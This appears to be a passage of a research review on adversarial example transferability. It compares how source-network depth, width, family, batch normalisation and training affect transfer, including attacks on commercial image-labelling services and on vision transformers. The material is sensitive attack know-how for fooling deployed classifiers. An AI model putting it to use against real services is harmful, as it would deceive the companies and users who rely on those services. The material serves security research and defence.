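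Current attacks transfer more often. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods, including its own, that average gradients over 21 distorted views of the image (stretched, tilted, shuffled and so on) and add momentum. The attacks used ε = 16 and ten steps, and the source models included ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, the pair with the largest direction gap in 2018. With the paper's own method, images from ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 99.6% of the time, and images from ResNet-101 fooled it 94.2% of the time. The corresponding rates in 2018, with five plain steps and almost the same ε, were 49.2% and 46.9%.

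Which of the two sources is better now depends almost entirely on the target. Against DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, ResNet-18 was the better source under all six methods. Against three transformers (ViT-B/16, PiT and CaiT), ResNet-101 was better under all six. The margins vary widely with the method. Against ViT-B/16, ResNet-101 led by 2.5 points under the new attack and by 24.9 under an older one called SID. Liu, Ye and colleagues did not use ResNet-101 as a target, so their results don't measure the direction gap. But they show that a small source's advantage against convolutional targets can persist under stronger attacks than the weak ones that first revealed it.

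## Eighteen classifiers and 306 pairs: family against size

The main transfer matrices of 2016 and early 2018 covered five and six networks. Su and colleagues built one with 18, which gives 306 ordered pairs of a source and a different target. The networks range in size from a MobileNet with 0.5 million parameters to VGG-19 with 144 million. They fall into seven families: AlexNet, two VGGs, five Inception networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets, three MobileNets, and NASNet, whose building blocks came from an automated search.

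Su and colleagues mainly studied whether more accurate classifiers are easier to fool, and concluded that they are. They also concluded that when the attacker has a network's gradient, the network's family affects how easily it is fooled more than its size does. Their transfer results also suggest that family matters more, but they provide less evidence about size than one might expect from eighteen networks.

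### Four attacks and one definition of transfer

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. For each source classifier, they dropped the images it misclassified and attacked the rest in three ways, aiming for any wrong label, a random wrong label, and the label with the lowest probability.

Two of their four attacks, FGSM and I-FGSM, work within a fixed budget ε. The other two look for the smallest change that succeeds. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises

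λ · f(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖²

where x₀ is the original image, x the altered one and t the wanted label. The function f is the highest score of any other label minus the score of t, and it stops falling once it reaches −κ. A larger κ therefore pushes the image further past the boundary between labels. The fourth attack, EAD-L1, adds a penalty on the summed absolute changes, which favours changing fewer pixels.

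In the untargeted setting, FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, EAD-L1 and C&W. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed, while C&W changes the image only as much as it needs to, so the size of the changes probably explains part of this ranking.

Su and colleagues include images that failed to fool the source network in the denominator of their transfer rate. This hardly matters for I-FGSM, which succeeds on nearly every image, but it matters a great deal for C&W and EAD-L1 with a large κ. On one of the small MobileNets, a targeted attack with κ = 40 almost never succeeded, although the network was among the easiest to fool by other measures. Su and colleagues explain that networks produce scores on different scales, so a lead of 40 is much harder to reach on some than on others. Under their definition, such a network would look like a poor source for a reason unrelated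 to how well its successful images transfer.

For targeted attacks they counted a hit if the wanted label was among the target's five most probable labels.

The networks also take images of different sizes. Resizing an adversarial image can destroy much of its effect, so Su and colleagues cropped the centre when the target needed a smaller image and added a white border when it needed a larger one. Both operations change the image the target receives, and the change depends on the direction of transfer.

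### Near-complete transfer inside a family

With untargeted I-FGSM at ε = 0.3, images made on a ResNet, DenseNet or VGG fooled other members of the same family nearly 100% of the time, regardless of depth. Transfer to other families could be much weaker. Su and colleagues suggested that an attacker could therefore identify an unknown classifier's architecture by sending it images made on each family and seeing which set fooled it most often. A later matrix of 69 classifiers addresses which networks group together.

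The VGGs were the exception to the family pattern. Images made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred well to all the other networks under every attack, whether targeted or untargeted. Su and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG is a plain stack of convolutions, which they call the stem of all the other networks. They also say that the most transferable family may vary with the attack, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.

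Transfer could also be lopsided. Images made on VGG-16 fooled Inception-v2 very often, while images made on Inception-v2 did much worse against VGG.

### How large is ε = 0.3?

Su and colleagues don't state the unit of ε. Their formula for the C&W attack limits pixel values to between 0 and 1, and on that scale an ε of 0.3 is 76.5 steps out of 255.

Their other results fit this reading. They measured the smallest budget with which targeted I-FGSM succeeds on each source, and fitted a line through the networks with the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness:

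smallest budget = (2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2) / 100

AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, comes out at about 0.038, and NASNet, with 82.7%, at about 0.011. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, these would be a few hundredths of a step, which an ordinary image file cannot store. On a scale from 0 to 1 they are about 9.6 and 2.8 steps, which is plausible. Even if pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as some networks require internally, 0.3 would be 38 steps.

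A budget of 76.5 is nearly five times the usual 16. It can move a mid-grey pixel with the value 128 to anywhere from about 51 to 205, a change a person would see at once. The budget is also about 8 times what the fitted line gives for fooling AlexNet directly, and 27 times what it gives for NASNet. Su and colleagues also ran I-FGSM with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, or 25.5 and 51 on the same scale. Transfer rose with the budget, and the family pattern and the strength of the VGGs appeared at all three budgets.

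### What the saturated cells hide

The budget makes the matrix nearly useless for comparing the two directions of transfer. If ResNet-50 fools ResNet-152 99% of the time and the reverse rate is 100%, the gap is one point, but it could hardly have been larger because both rates are at or near their maximum. The ResNets classify about 760 of the 1,000 images correctly, so one point is about eight images.

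Within these families, depth does not prevent transfer when the perturbation budget is large, so an attacker with a ResNet-50 can fool a ResNet-152 almost every time. At a smaller budget, transfer may not be equally easy from shallow to deep and from deep to shallow. At ε = 15, Wu and colleagues found gaps of 10.7 and 13.8 points between shallow and deep ResNets.

The three DenseNets could have helped to separate the effects of depth and width, because they differ in depth and DenseNet-161 also has wider layers. They can't do so if every cell is close to 100%.

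Outside the saturated cells, one could still compare sources against a fixed target, for example ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 against Inception-v3, but Su and colleagues draw no conclusion of that kind. Their one finding on depth is that, within the ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks, I-FGSM needed slightly larger changes to fool the deeper versions. That agrees with the idea that deeper networks are somewhat harder targets.

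Differences between families were much larger than this effect. AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, was the most robust of the 18 classifiers, and MobileNet-0.50-160, with about 1.4 million, was more vulnerable on every measure. But AlexNet is far less accurate than most of the others, and accuracy predicted robustness better than size did in this study.

### Why the MobileNets can't isolate width

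The three MobileNets seem to offer the clearest test of width. The first number in each name is a multiplier for the number of channels in every layer. The second is the width and height of the input image in pixels, although Su and colleagues list it as the number of layers.

| Network | Width multiplier | Input size (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-0.25-128 | 0.25 | 128 | 0.5 | 41.5 |
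| MobileNet-0.50-160 | 0.50 | 160 | 1.4 | 59.1 |
| MobileNet-1.0-224 | 1.0 | 224 | 4.3 | 70.9 |

Width, image size and accuracy all rise together across the MobileNets. Su and colleagues do not list them among the families with near-complete transfer, and the results for transfer between them are hard to interpret for at least two reasons.

One is the cropping. An image made on the largest MobileNet loses two thirds of its area to fit the smallest. In the other direction, the whole image fits but fills only a third of the larger network's input, with white around it. Either change could make a classifier err without any attack, and Su and colleagues report no control with unaltered images.

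The other is accuracy. Su and colleagues dropped images that the source misclassified, but their definition of transfer doesn't exclude images that the target misclassified. The largest MobileNet gets about 709 of 1,000 images right and the smallest about 415. So even if the smallest were right only on images that the largest also gets right, it would misclassify at least 294 of those 709, or 41%, before any alteration. In the other direction, the minimum is zero. A 41-point gap between directions in favour of the wide network could therefore arise without any adversarial effect.

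The same calculation gives at least 2.8% for images transferred from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50, and 3.5% from DenseNet-161 to DenseNet-121, so the problem is small in those families and severe in the MobileNets. Su and colleagues used the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly to confirm the link between accuracy and robustness, but they did not recompute the transfer matrix on them.

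### The VGG conflict

In the same year, Wu and colleagues found that adversarial images made on VGG-13 fooled ResNet-101 only 10.8% of the time. VGG models were the worst sources in their matrix but the best in Su and colleagues' matrix.

The goal of the attack can't explain this, because Wu and colleagues' matrix covers untargeted attacks and Su and colleagues found the VGGs strong in both targeted and untargeted attacks. The definition of the rate can't explain it either, since both studies divide by all the adversarial images made on the source model.

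The difference in budget, 15 steps against 76.5, is a more plausible explanation. The only other early study to rank VGG-16 among the best sources, the 2016 comparison of five networks, also used large changes. But Su and colleagues still found the VGGs to be strong sources at 25.5 steps, which is much closer to 15. A large budget may help VGG sources catch up, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

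Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, object to this kind of comparison because earlier studies, including that of Su and colleagues, usually ran each attack with only one or a few settings, so a ranking may reflect those settings. They instead run a strong attack to completion and then clip the same image to a series of limits from 0 to 150, which allows a comparison at each limit.

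The weights differ too, and the difference that probably matters most is batch normalisation, which the VGGs of Wu and colleagues had and those of Su and colleagues, from Google's TensorFlow-Slim library, lacked. Benz and colleagues tested this directly on ImageNet by attacking VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with and without normalisation. The transfer rates for I-FGSM, in percent, against four targets were:

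| Source | Normalised? | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | yes | 32.3 | 49.5 | 58.8 | 20.1 |
| VGG-19 | no | 48.1 | 65.7 | 77.6 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 86.2 | 80.1 | 73.4 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 95.5 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 72.1 |

Removing normalisation from VGG-19 raises its rate by 12 to 19 points, which accounts for a good part of the conflict. The two middle rows come closest to Su and colleagues' matrix, where a plain VGG was compared with networks that mostly had normalisation. In those rows, VGG-19 has a higher rate than ResNet-50 against MobileNet-v2 and nearly the same rate against Inception-v3. But it is 14 points behind against DenseNet-121 and far behind against ResNet-152, which is in the same family as ResNet-50. The test therefore weakens Wu and colleagues' result but does not restore Su and colleagues' result.

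This comparison also counts against the idea that VGG images transfer well because VGG is simple. ResNet-50 images transfer better than VGG images to all four targets, by 17 to 47 points when neither source has normalisation and by 14 to 54 points when both do.

Normalisation doesn't explain all the differences in transfer. Images made on Wu and colleagues' normalised VGG-19 with 100 small steps fooled ResNet-152 16.7% of the time, while images made on Benz and colleagues' normalised VGG-19 fooled it 32.3% of the time. The number of steps may partly explain the gap. Wu and colleagues' one-step attack transferred better than their many-step one from either VGG to every ResNet and DenseNet, and Su and colleagues also found that fewer steps usually transferred better.

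Training time also affects transfer. Benz and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 through training and found that adversarial images made with it transferred best after relatively few epochs and then gradually worse. Two copies of the same architecture can therefore differ in how well their images transfer because one trained for longer.

### The target side of batch normalisation

Normalisation also makes a network easier to fool. When Galloway and colleagues attacked PyTorch's VGGs directly with PGD, top-5 accuracy was 8.5 to 11 points lower for the normalised versions than for the plain ones, depending on depth. When they transferred adversarial images from VGG-11 to VGGs with 11 to 19 layers, the targets were 10.5 to 16.4 points more accurate if only the source had normalisation than if only the target did.

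*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports the same tendency across families. Its attack trains a generator network to produce changes that push images towards a chosen label. Generators trained against DenseNets and ResNets fooled VGGs with normalisation more often than VGGs without it.

Together, these results suggest why the two 2018 studies disagree even about the direction of the asymmetry. A plain VGG is a fairly good source and a hard target, so VGG-16 fooled Inception-v2 easily, while the reverse attack was much less successful. A normalised VGG is a poor source and an easy target, and in the matrix of Wu and colleagues, images from ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 58.0% of the time, against 26.8% the other way. In the additive model, adding normalisation to VGG lowers its source strength and raises its vulnerability, and both effects shift the gap in the same direction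 for reasons unrelated to depth or parameter count.

Removing normalisation from ResNet-50 raised its transfer rate against Inception-v3 from 34.2% to 72.1%, a larger change than any that came from varying depth within a family in the early ImageNet studies. The network also became less accurate on clean images, however (71.6% against 76.5%). Benz and colleagues also measured the cosine between a network's gradient at an image and its gradient after a small random shift of the image, which is low where the loss surface is rough. Normalisation clearly lowered the cosine, whereas extra depth lowered it slightly and extra width raised it slightly. The gains from gradient averaging hinted that rough gradients make deep networks worse sources, but if so, depth alone contributes little of the roughness.

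### VGG as a source since 2018

Later work has only partly kept the advice to start from a VGG. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* compared four VGGs as sources against commercial image services in 2022. VGG-16 was significantly better than VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19, which were about equal. The four have similar parameter counts, so this mostly compares depth, and transfer peaked at VGG-16 rather than rising or falling steadily. This fits the choice of VGG-16, but a comparison within the family can't show whether VGGs are better sources than other families.

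That paper interprets the peak as evidence that a source needs an appropriate depth. But it tested only one network at each depth, and copies of one architecture can differ, so it is equally possible that this particular VGG-16 happened to be a good source. Networks of one family can also differ in what they respond to. In a small example from *Targeted Perturbations*, the generators for the label "snowmobile" emphasised the vehicle's blades when trained against DenseNet-121 and a background of pine trees when trained against DenseNet-169.

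By 2026 the default source had changed. Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses ResNet-50 unless otherwise specified. Among the seven other ordinarily trained networks, VGG-16 was the easiest to fool with images made on ResNet-50, whether the attack was FGSM, I-FGSM or I-FGSM with momentum. With momentum, the success rate was 57.9% on VGG-16, 53.4% on MobileNet-v2 and 37.4% on Inception-v3.

This choice of default doesn't refute Su and colleagues, because the benchmark's main comparisons have a row for ResNet-50 but none for a VGG. The best direct evidence is still the four-row comparison by Benz and colleagues, which favours ResNet-50. An attacker choosing a source today would have little reason to pick a VGG for its family alone, and better reason to look for a network without batch normalisation.

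## Small and medium ResNets against commercial image services

The early transfer matrices pair public networks whose sizes are known. Many real targets are commercial services that label customers' images without revealing the model's architecture or parameters (Zhao et al., 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). An attacker can't compute a gradient on such a service, so nobody can measure a direction gap. Researchers can only make the fixed-target comparison, testing which of several source models fools the service most often.

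Yuhao Mao, Chong Fu and colleagues ran this comparison on a large scale in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. Their main source models were ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and their targets were the image services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. They suspected that the services' models were far more complicated than the ResNets. That is plausible, since Amazon claims access to billions of images a day, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

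### 180 settings

For the main task, object classification, Mao and colleagues took ten ImageNet categories with about 500 images each and used 80% of the images for training. They either retrained only the last layer of a ResNet pretrained on all of ImageNet or trained a ResNet from scratch. They used the training images alone, added distorted copies of them, or added adversarial images. These choices give six networks at each depth, 18 in all.

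They attacked every network with nine methods, including FGSM, ten-step PGD and C&W. Another method, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a boundary between labels. UAP builds a single change that works on many images. Step-LLC takes one step towards the label with the lowest probability.

Each task had 180 settings. The 18 networks and nine attacks make 162, and two more architectures, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, appear to account for the other 18. With 200 photographs per setting, each task needed 36,000 adversarial images. The second task was to tell men from women in photographs of faces, a feature Google's service doesn't offer. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 out of 255. Mao and colleagues could see mild noise at this level and called their experiments a stress test.

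### When a service counts as fooled

A commercial service returns several labels, each with a confidence score, drawn from a much larger vocabulary than ImageNet's. AWS labelled one photograph of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%), so scoring only the top label would count a sensible answer as an error.

Mao and colleagues first discarded labels that scored below 50% on AWS and Google, or below 10% on Baidu and Alibaba, which give many of their labels low scores. Then, for each category and service, they read the labels that the service gave to unaltered images and picked out by hand the ones that fitted, such as "sports" for a baseball.

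The misclassification rate is the share of adversarial images for which none of the service's remaining labels was on the list for the image's true category. The matching rate is the share for which the service returned a label that fitted the source model's wrong answer. A service can return right and wrong labels together, so an image can count as matched without counting as misclassified.

If the list of labels accepted as correct is too long, some successful attacks are missed, and if it is too short, some failed attacks are counted as successes. Mao and colleagues therefore warn against using their rates to rank the four companies. The problem is much smaller when comparing source models of different depths, because all of them are tested with the same lists, cut-offs and photographs.

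### The depth coefficients

To separate the factors, Mao and colleagues fitted an ordinary least squares regression, which looks for the sum of separate contributions that comes closest to the measured rates:

misclassification rate ≈ service + pretraining + training data + attack + depth

For object classification there are 648 observations, one for each of the 162 ResNet settings on each of the four services. ResNet-18 is the reference for depth, so the coefficient for ResNet-50 is the average change in the rate when ResNet-50 replaces ResNet-18 and everything else stays the same. UAP is the reference for attacks. Some of the coefficients, in percentage points, are:

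| Change | Objects | Women's faces | Men's faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 instead of ResNet-18 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 | 0.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Pretraining instead of none | −1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| FGSM instead of UAP | 7.3 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| PGD instead of UAP | 0.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepFool instead of UAP | −5.0 | −1.3 | 0.8 |

On objects, depth made no detectable difference. The standard errors are about 0.3 points, so if they are right, an advantage of even one point would have been visible. On faces, the shallowest ResNet was the best source. ResNet-50's 2-point deficit is large relative to the success rates, because attacks on faces rarely worked. The coefficients imply that images made on ResNet-18 succeeded 6.9% of the time on women's faces and 7.7% on men's, compared with 5.0% and 5.7% for ResNet-50.

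The attack and the service mattered far more than the depth of the ResNet. Object misclassification averaged 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on AWS and 6.4% on Alibaba. Differences between services explain 64.5% of the variation in these rates. Adding pretraining, training data and the attack raises this to 89.9%, and adding depth as well leaves it at 89.9%. For faces, adding depth raises the share of variation explained by about two percentage points.

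The effect of depth also depends on training, which the averages don't show. On women's faces, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on plain data was 2.3 points worse than the corresponding ResNet-18, but with adversarial training it was 1.2 points better. Mao and colleagues call such interactions "highly chaotic" and advise trial and error. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since there seems to have been only one network for each combination. The regression also treats all observations at a given depth as independent, although they come from six networks. Its standard errors are therefore probably too small, and the deficit of ResNet-50 on faces is less certain than its p-value (below 0.01) suggests.

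### How much of the effect is noise?

Another experiment by Mao and colleagues makes the equal results on objects harder to interpret. They noticed that the misclassification rate rose with the ℓ2 norm of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values), with a correlation above 0.8. To test this, they moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, without using a gradient, and redrew the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled the source model. These images fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and AWS 16.5%.

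Random noise, filtered only by whether it fooled the source model, averaged 29.4% over the four services. FGSM, the best-known gradient attack, also changes nearly every pixel value by 0.1, but its average was lower, at about 21% as estimated from the regression coefficients.

The services probably often failed simply because the images were noisy. In that case, the source model's depth would have little effect on the results, whatever its effect on the gradient. The comparison is imperfect, because selecting noise that fools the source model may also select noise that transfers. Still, three ResNets that perform equally well at ε = 25 may differ at 8 or 16.

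### Is a middling depth best?

Mao and colleagues concluded that depth has a non-monotonic effect, with a source model of suitable depth beating both shallower and deeper ones. The regressions on commercial services don't show this pattern for ResNets. The evidence for it comes from two further experiments, one of which compared four VGGs and found that VGG-16 did best.

The other experiment targeted a local VGG-16. It used the ResNets trained on plain data, with and without pretraining, and all nine attacks, which gives 18 paired comparisons between any two depths. ResNet-34 fooled the VGG-16 more often than ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) or ResNet-50 (p = 0.035) did. The p-values come from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether they tend to favor one depth.

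This is weak evidence for a general rule. Each depth is represented by only two networks, and nine attacks on the same network aren't nine independent trials. With p-values this close to 0.05, correcting for that could easily make the result non-significant. And with only three depths, the middle one would come first a third of the time even if depth made no difference.

*Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* (2025) found a similar pattern in networks that learn a function for each connection instead of a single weight. Adversarial images made on one-layer source networks transferred very poorly, and transfer gradually declined as depth grew towards five layers. The paper attributes the one-layer result to the network being too shallow to fit the data. That could explain why source networks need a minimum depth, but ResNet-18 is unlikely to be near that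 minimum on a task with ten categories.

### Simple in what sense?

Mao and colleagues say their finding is inconsistent with *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, in which Ambra Demontis, Marco Melis and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer better when the source model is less complex. But the two groups measured complexity differently. Mao and colleagues used the number of layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues measured how much a model's loss changes after retraining on different data.

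Their theory starts from a small change to the image. Suppose that the attacker moves the image a distance ε along the source's gradient g_s. If the target's loss is roughly linear nearby, with gradient g_t, it rises by

ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos(g_s, g_t)

Here ‖g_t‖ is the target's vulnerability and the cosine is its alignment with the source. The source enters only through the direction of its gradient, and its number of layers doesn't appear. The formula assumes one straight step, so it leaves out the risk that a many-step attack fits the image to the source's own local bumps. Demontis and colleagues estimate this risk with the variance of the source's loss ℓ at an image x with label y, over copies trained on different samples of data:

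V(x, y) = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

If V is high, even another copy of the same model may not share those bumps.

They tested this with pairs of neural networks that differed in regularisation. Both networks in a pair had two hidden layers of 50 units, so they had the same number of parameters, but only one was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. With ten training samples for each model, attacks from sources with a higher V transferred less well, and the more strongly regularised network in a pair was on average the better source. The same held for linear models and for networks with 200 units per layer that detected Android malware.

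The two results are therefore compatible. Demontis and colleagues varied regularisation at a fixed size, while Mao and colleagues varied depth without measuring V, which they considered to require too much computation for their networks. Demontis and colleagues mention the number of hidden units as one factor that controls complexity, but they never compared neural networks of different sizes as sources. They also warn that complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

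Depth could still matter indirectly if deeper networks had more variable losses, but the evidence for this link is weak. Benz and colleagues found that extra depth made gradients only slightly rougher. Mao and colleagues also object to very simple sources on practical grounds, because a two-layer network like those in the earlier paper reached only about 15% accuracy on their ten object categories, where guessing would give 10%.

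### Changing the training instead of the depth

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, used the code of Mao and colleagues to attack AWS, Baidu and Alibaba again. They varied how they trained the source and not its depth. The results for untargeted attacks with ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, in percent, were:

| Training of the source | AWS | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
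| Ordinary | 13.4 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| CutMix (patches from other photographs) | 10.8 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| Light adversarial training | 24.0 | 60.4 | 82.6 |
| Heavy adversarial training | 16.0 | 53.4 | 60.0 |
| Two regularisers combined (SAM and IR) | 28.4 | 63.8 | 93.4 |

IR penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. On Alibaba, the gap between the best and worst rows is 64 points, while Mao and colleagues found a depth effect of 0.2 points on objects. Their regression also showed no strong effect of adversarial training or data augmentation. Zhang and colleagues contradict both findings, and the rows for light and heavy adversarial training suggest one reason: the effect depends on the strength of the training.

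Their results also qualify the claim that less complex models make better sources. They measured smoothness by how sharply the loss surface curves, and argue that smoother models are less complex in the sense of Demontis and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, SAM produced less smooth networks than IR but better sources in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, IR produced the better source in 11 of 12. Smoothness and alignment with the target's gradient, neither of which measures model size, together explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in success, depending on the target and budget.

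### Newer services and newer attacks

The companies have since changed at least two of the four services. According to *Amazon Rekognition adds labels and improves accuracy of existing labels for video* (2022), AWS updated its image-labelling model in November 2022, adding 600 labels and improving the accuracy of more than 2,000 others. Google Cloud announced a new label detection model in August 2024. The rates that Mao and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could fool the same services today.

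Later attacks did much better without using a deeper source model. In *StyLess* (2023), images made on ResNet-50 changed the top label from Google's service for 85.2% of 1,000 photographs, compared with 75.6% for an older attack. That test is more lenient than requiring every suitable label to disappear. The targeted attacks in *S4ST* (2024) are stronger evidence. Images made on a single ResNet-50 got the attacker's chosen label, or a close equivalent, from Google, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu 69.6% of the time on average. Unaltered images never got such a label from Baidu, the only service where this was checked. The corresponding average rates in 2022 ranged from 2.9% on Baidu to 10.0% on Google.

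The success criteria differ, and the ResNet-50s of 2022 classified images into only ten categories, so better attacks explain only part of the increase. But a medium-sized source is clearly enough to fool a commercial service most of the time, and its size did not cause the low rates of 2022.

Such tests also need to measure clean accuracy. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that the services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei labelled only 60.3% of unaltered images correctly on average. An attack that did nothing would have appeared to succeed on the other 39.7%.

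None of these newer tests ranks sources by depth, because they report results for a single source or for several sources combined. Recent work on deployed systems has also shifted towards chat models that accept images. For example, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks 15 targets, using three CLIP models together as the source. The 2022 results for three ResNets therefore remain the most direct evidence on source depth against commercial classifiers, and they show no consistent advantage for any depth.

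## Vision transformers and convolutional networks of different sizes

The ResNets that Mao and colleagues used against commercial services had roughly 12 to 26 million parameters. Vision transformers and widened ResNets extend the range to almost a billion. Because vision transformers and ResNets have different architectures, comparing them does not isolate the effect of size, and several of the studies below varied both.

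### How a vision transformer reads an image

A vision transformer (ViT) processes an image as a sequence of patches, usually 196 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours), and a linear layer converts them into a vector called a token. The network adds one more vector, the class token, and passes all 197 through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, an attention step gives every token a weighted mixture of the others, and a small two-layer network then transforms each token separately. After the last block, a classifier computes the 1,000 scores from the class token alone.

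The names Tiny, Small, Base, Large and Huge usually refer to these sizes:

| Name | Blocks | Length of a token | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 12 | 192 | 5 |
| Small | 12 | 384 | 22 |
| Base | 12 | 768 | 86 |
| Large | 24 | 1,024 | 307 |
| Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 632 |

ViT-Tiny, Small and Base differ only in width, while Large and Huge are also deeper. A number after the name gives the patch size, so ViT-B/32 has about as many parameters as ViT-B/16 but splits the image into a quarter as many patches. The names are not fully standard. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) uses a ViT-Small with 8 blocks and 49 million parameters. CLIP and DINOv2 include transformers from the same size range, and a later study of 36 architectures covers ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base.

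### Transfer at one grey level

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ViT-Base, Large and Huge with ResNets of 23 to 965 million parameters. Some of the ResNets are widened. ResNet-101x3, for example, has 101 layers with three times the usual number of channels, which increases its size from 45 to 401 million parameters. Each network came in three versions, pretrained on 1.3 million images (the ImageNet competition set), 12.8 million (the larger ImageNet-21k) or 300 million (JFT-300M), except ViT-Huge, which came only in the two versions with more data.

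For the transfer test they left out ViT-Huge and matched four transformers with four ResNets. They ran eight steps of PGD on each network, using 1,000 validation images, and measured how much accuracy the other network in the pair lost. The table gives the loss in percentage points, first for images that went from the transformer to the ResNet and then for the reverse:

| Pair (millions of parameters) | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
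|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (86), ResNet-101x1 (45) | 1.9 / 0.4 | 1.1 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 0.4 |
| ViT-B/32 (86), ResNet-50x3 (207) | 1.6 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 1.7 / 0.3 |
| ViT-L/16 (307), ResNet-101x3 (401) | 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 |
| ViT-L/32 (307), ResNet-152x4 (965) | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.6 / −0.1 | 0.7 / 0.2 |

With the largest pretraining set, the ResNets lost 0.7 to 2.5 points and the transformers 0.2 to 0.6. In one case the transformer gained 0.1 points, or one image. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that adversarial changes do not transfer between the two families.

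That conclusion depends heavily on the perturbation budget, which was one grey level on the 0 to 255 scale. Most transfer studies allow 8 to 16. One grey level is enough when the attacker has access to the network itself, and PGD cut the accuracy of the JFT-300M networks to between 5% and 20%. The same changes had almost no effect on networks of the other family, but the experiment does not show whether that would hold at 16 grey levels.

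The differences are small but consistent. In all twelve comparisons, adversarial images made on the transformer transferred better to the ResNet than the ResNet's images did to the transformer, though once by only a tenth of a point. The pairs are only loosely matched in size. ViT-B/16 has nearly twice as many parameters as its ResNet, while in the other three pairs the ResNet is larger, by a factor of up to three. The transformer's images transferred better in both cases, so the direction of the difference seems to depend on architecture family and not size.

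### The size of the pretraining set

Averaged over the four pairs, the ResNets lost 1.5 points with 1.3 million pretraining images, 1.2 with 12.8 million and 1.7 with 300 million, which shows no trend. The transformers lost 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 points, a difference of about four images in a thousand, which is too small to show that more data protects them. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeated the test with FGSM, the transformers' average losses were 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0 points. At this budget, the amount of pretraining data has no consistent effect on transfer between the families.

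More pretraining data had a large effect on a different kind of image. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested the networks on unaltered photographs that other researchers had chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ViT-L/16 got 6.7% of them right with 1.3 million pretraining images, 28.1% with 12.8 million and 44.0% with 300 million. For ResNet-50x1 the figures were 4.2%, 9.9% and 11.4%, and for ResNet-152x4 they were 11.6%, 30.0% and 51.2%. The small network's mistakes carry over to other networks, and size and data together reduce them. But these are simply hard photographs, and a network that recognises objects better will do better on them, whether or not it resists computed changes.

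### The same families at sixteen grey levels

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, used a budget of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16 grey levels. They tested transformers, ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer (BiT) networks, the same line of widened ResNets that Bhojanapalli and colleagues used. For each pair they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly. They attacked with FGSM, PGD and a many-step attack with momentum, and reported whichever transferred best. The rates, in percent, were:

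| Source / target | ViT-B | ViT-L | BiT-50x1 | BiT-152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.9 | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| BiT-152x4 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 28.0 | – | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 24.4 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 26.8 | 89.4 | – |

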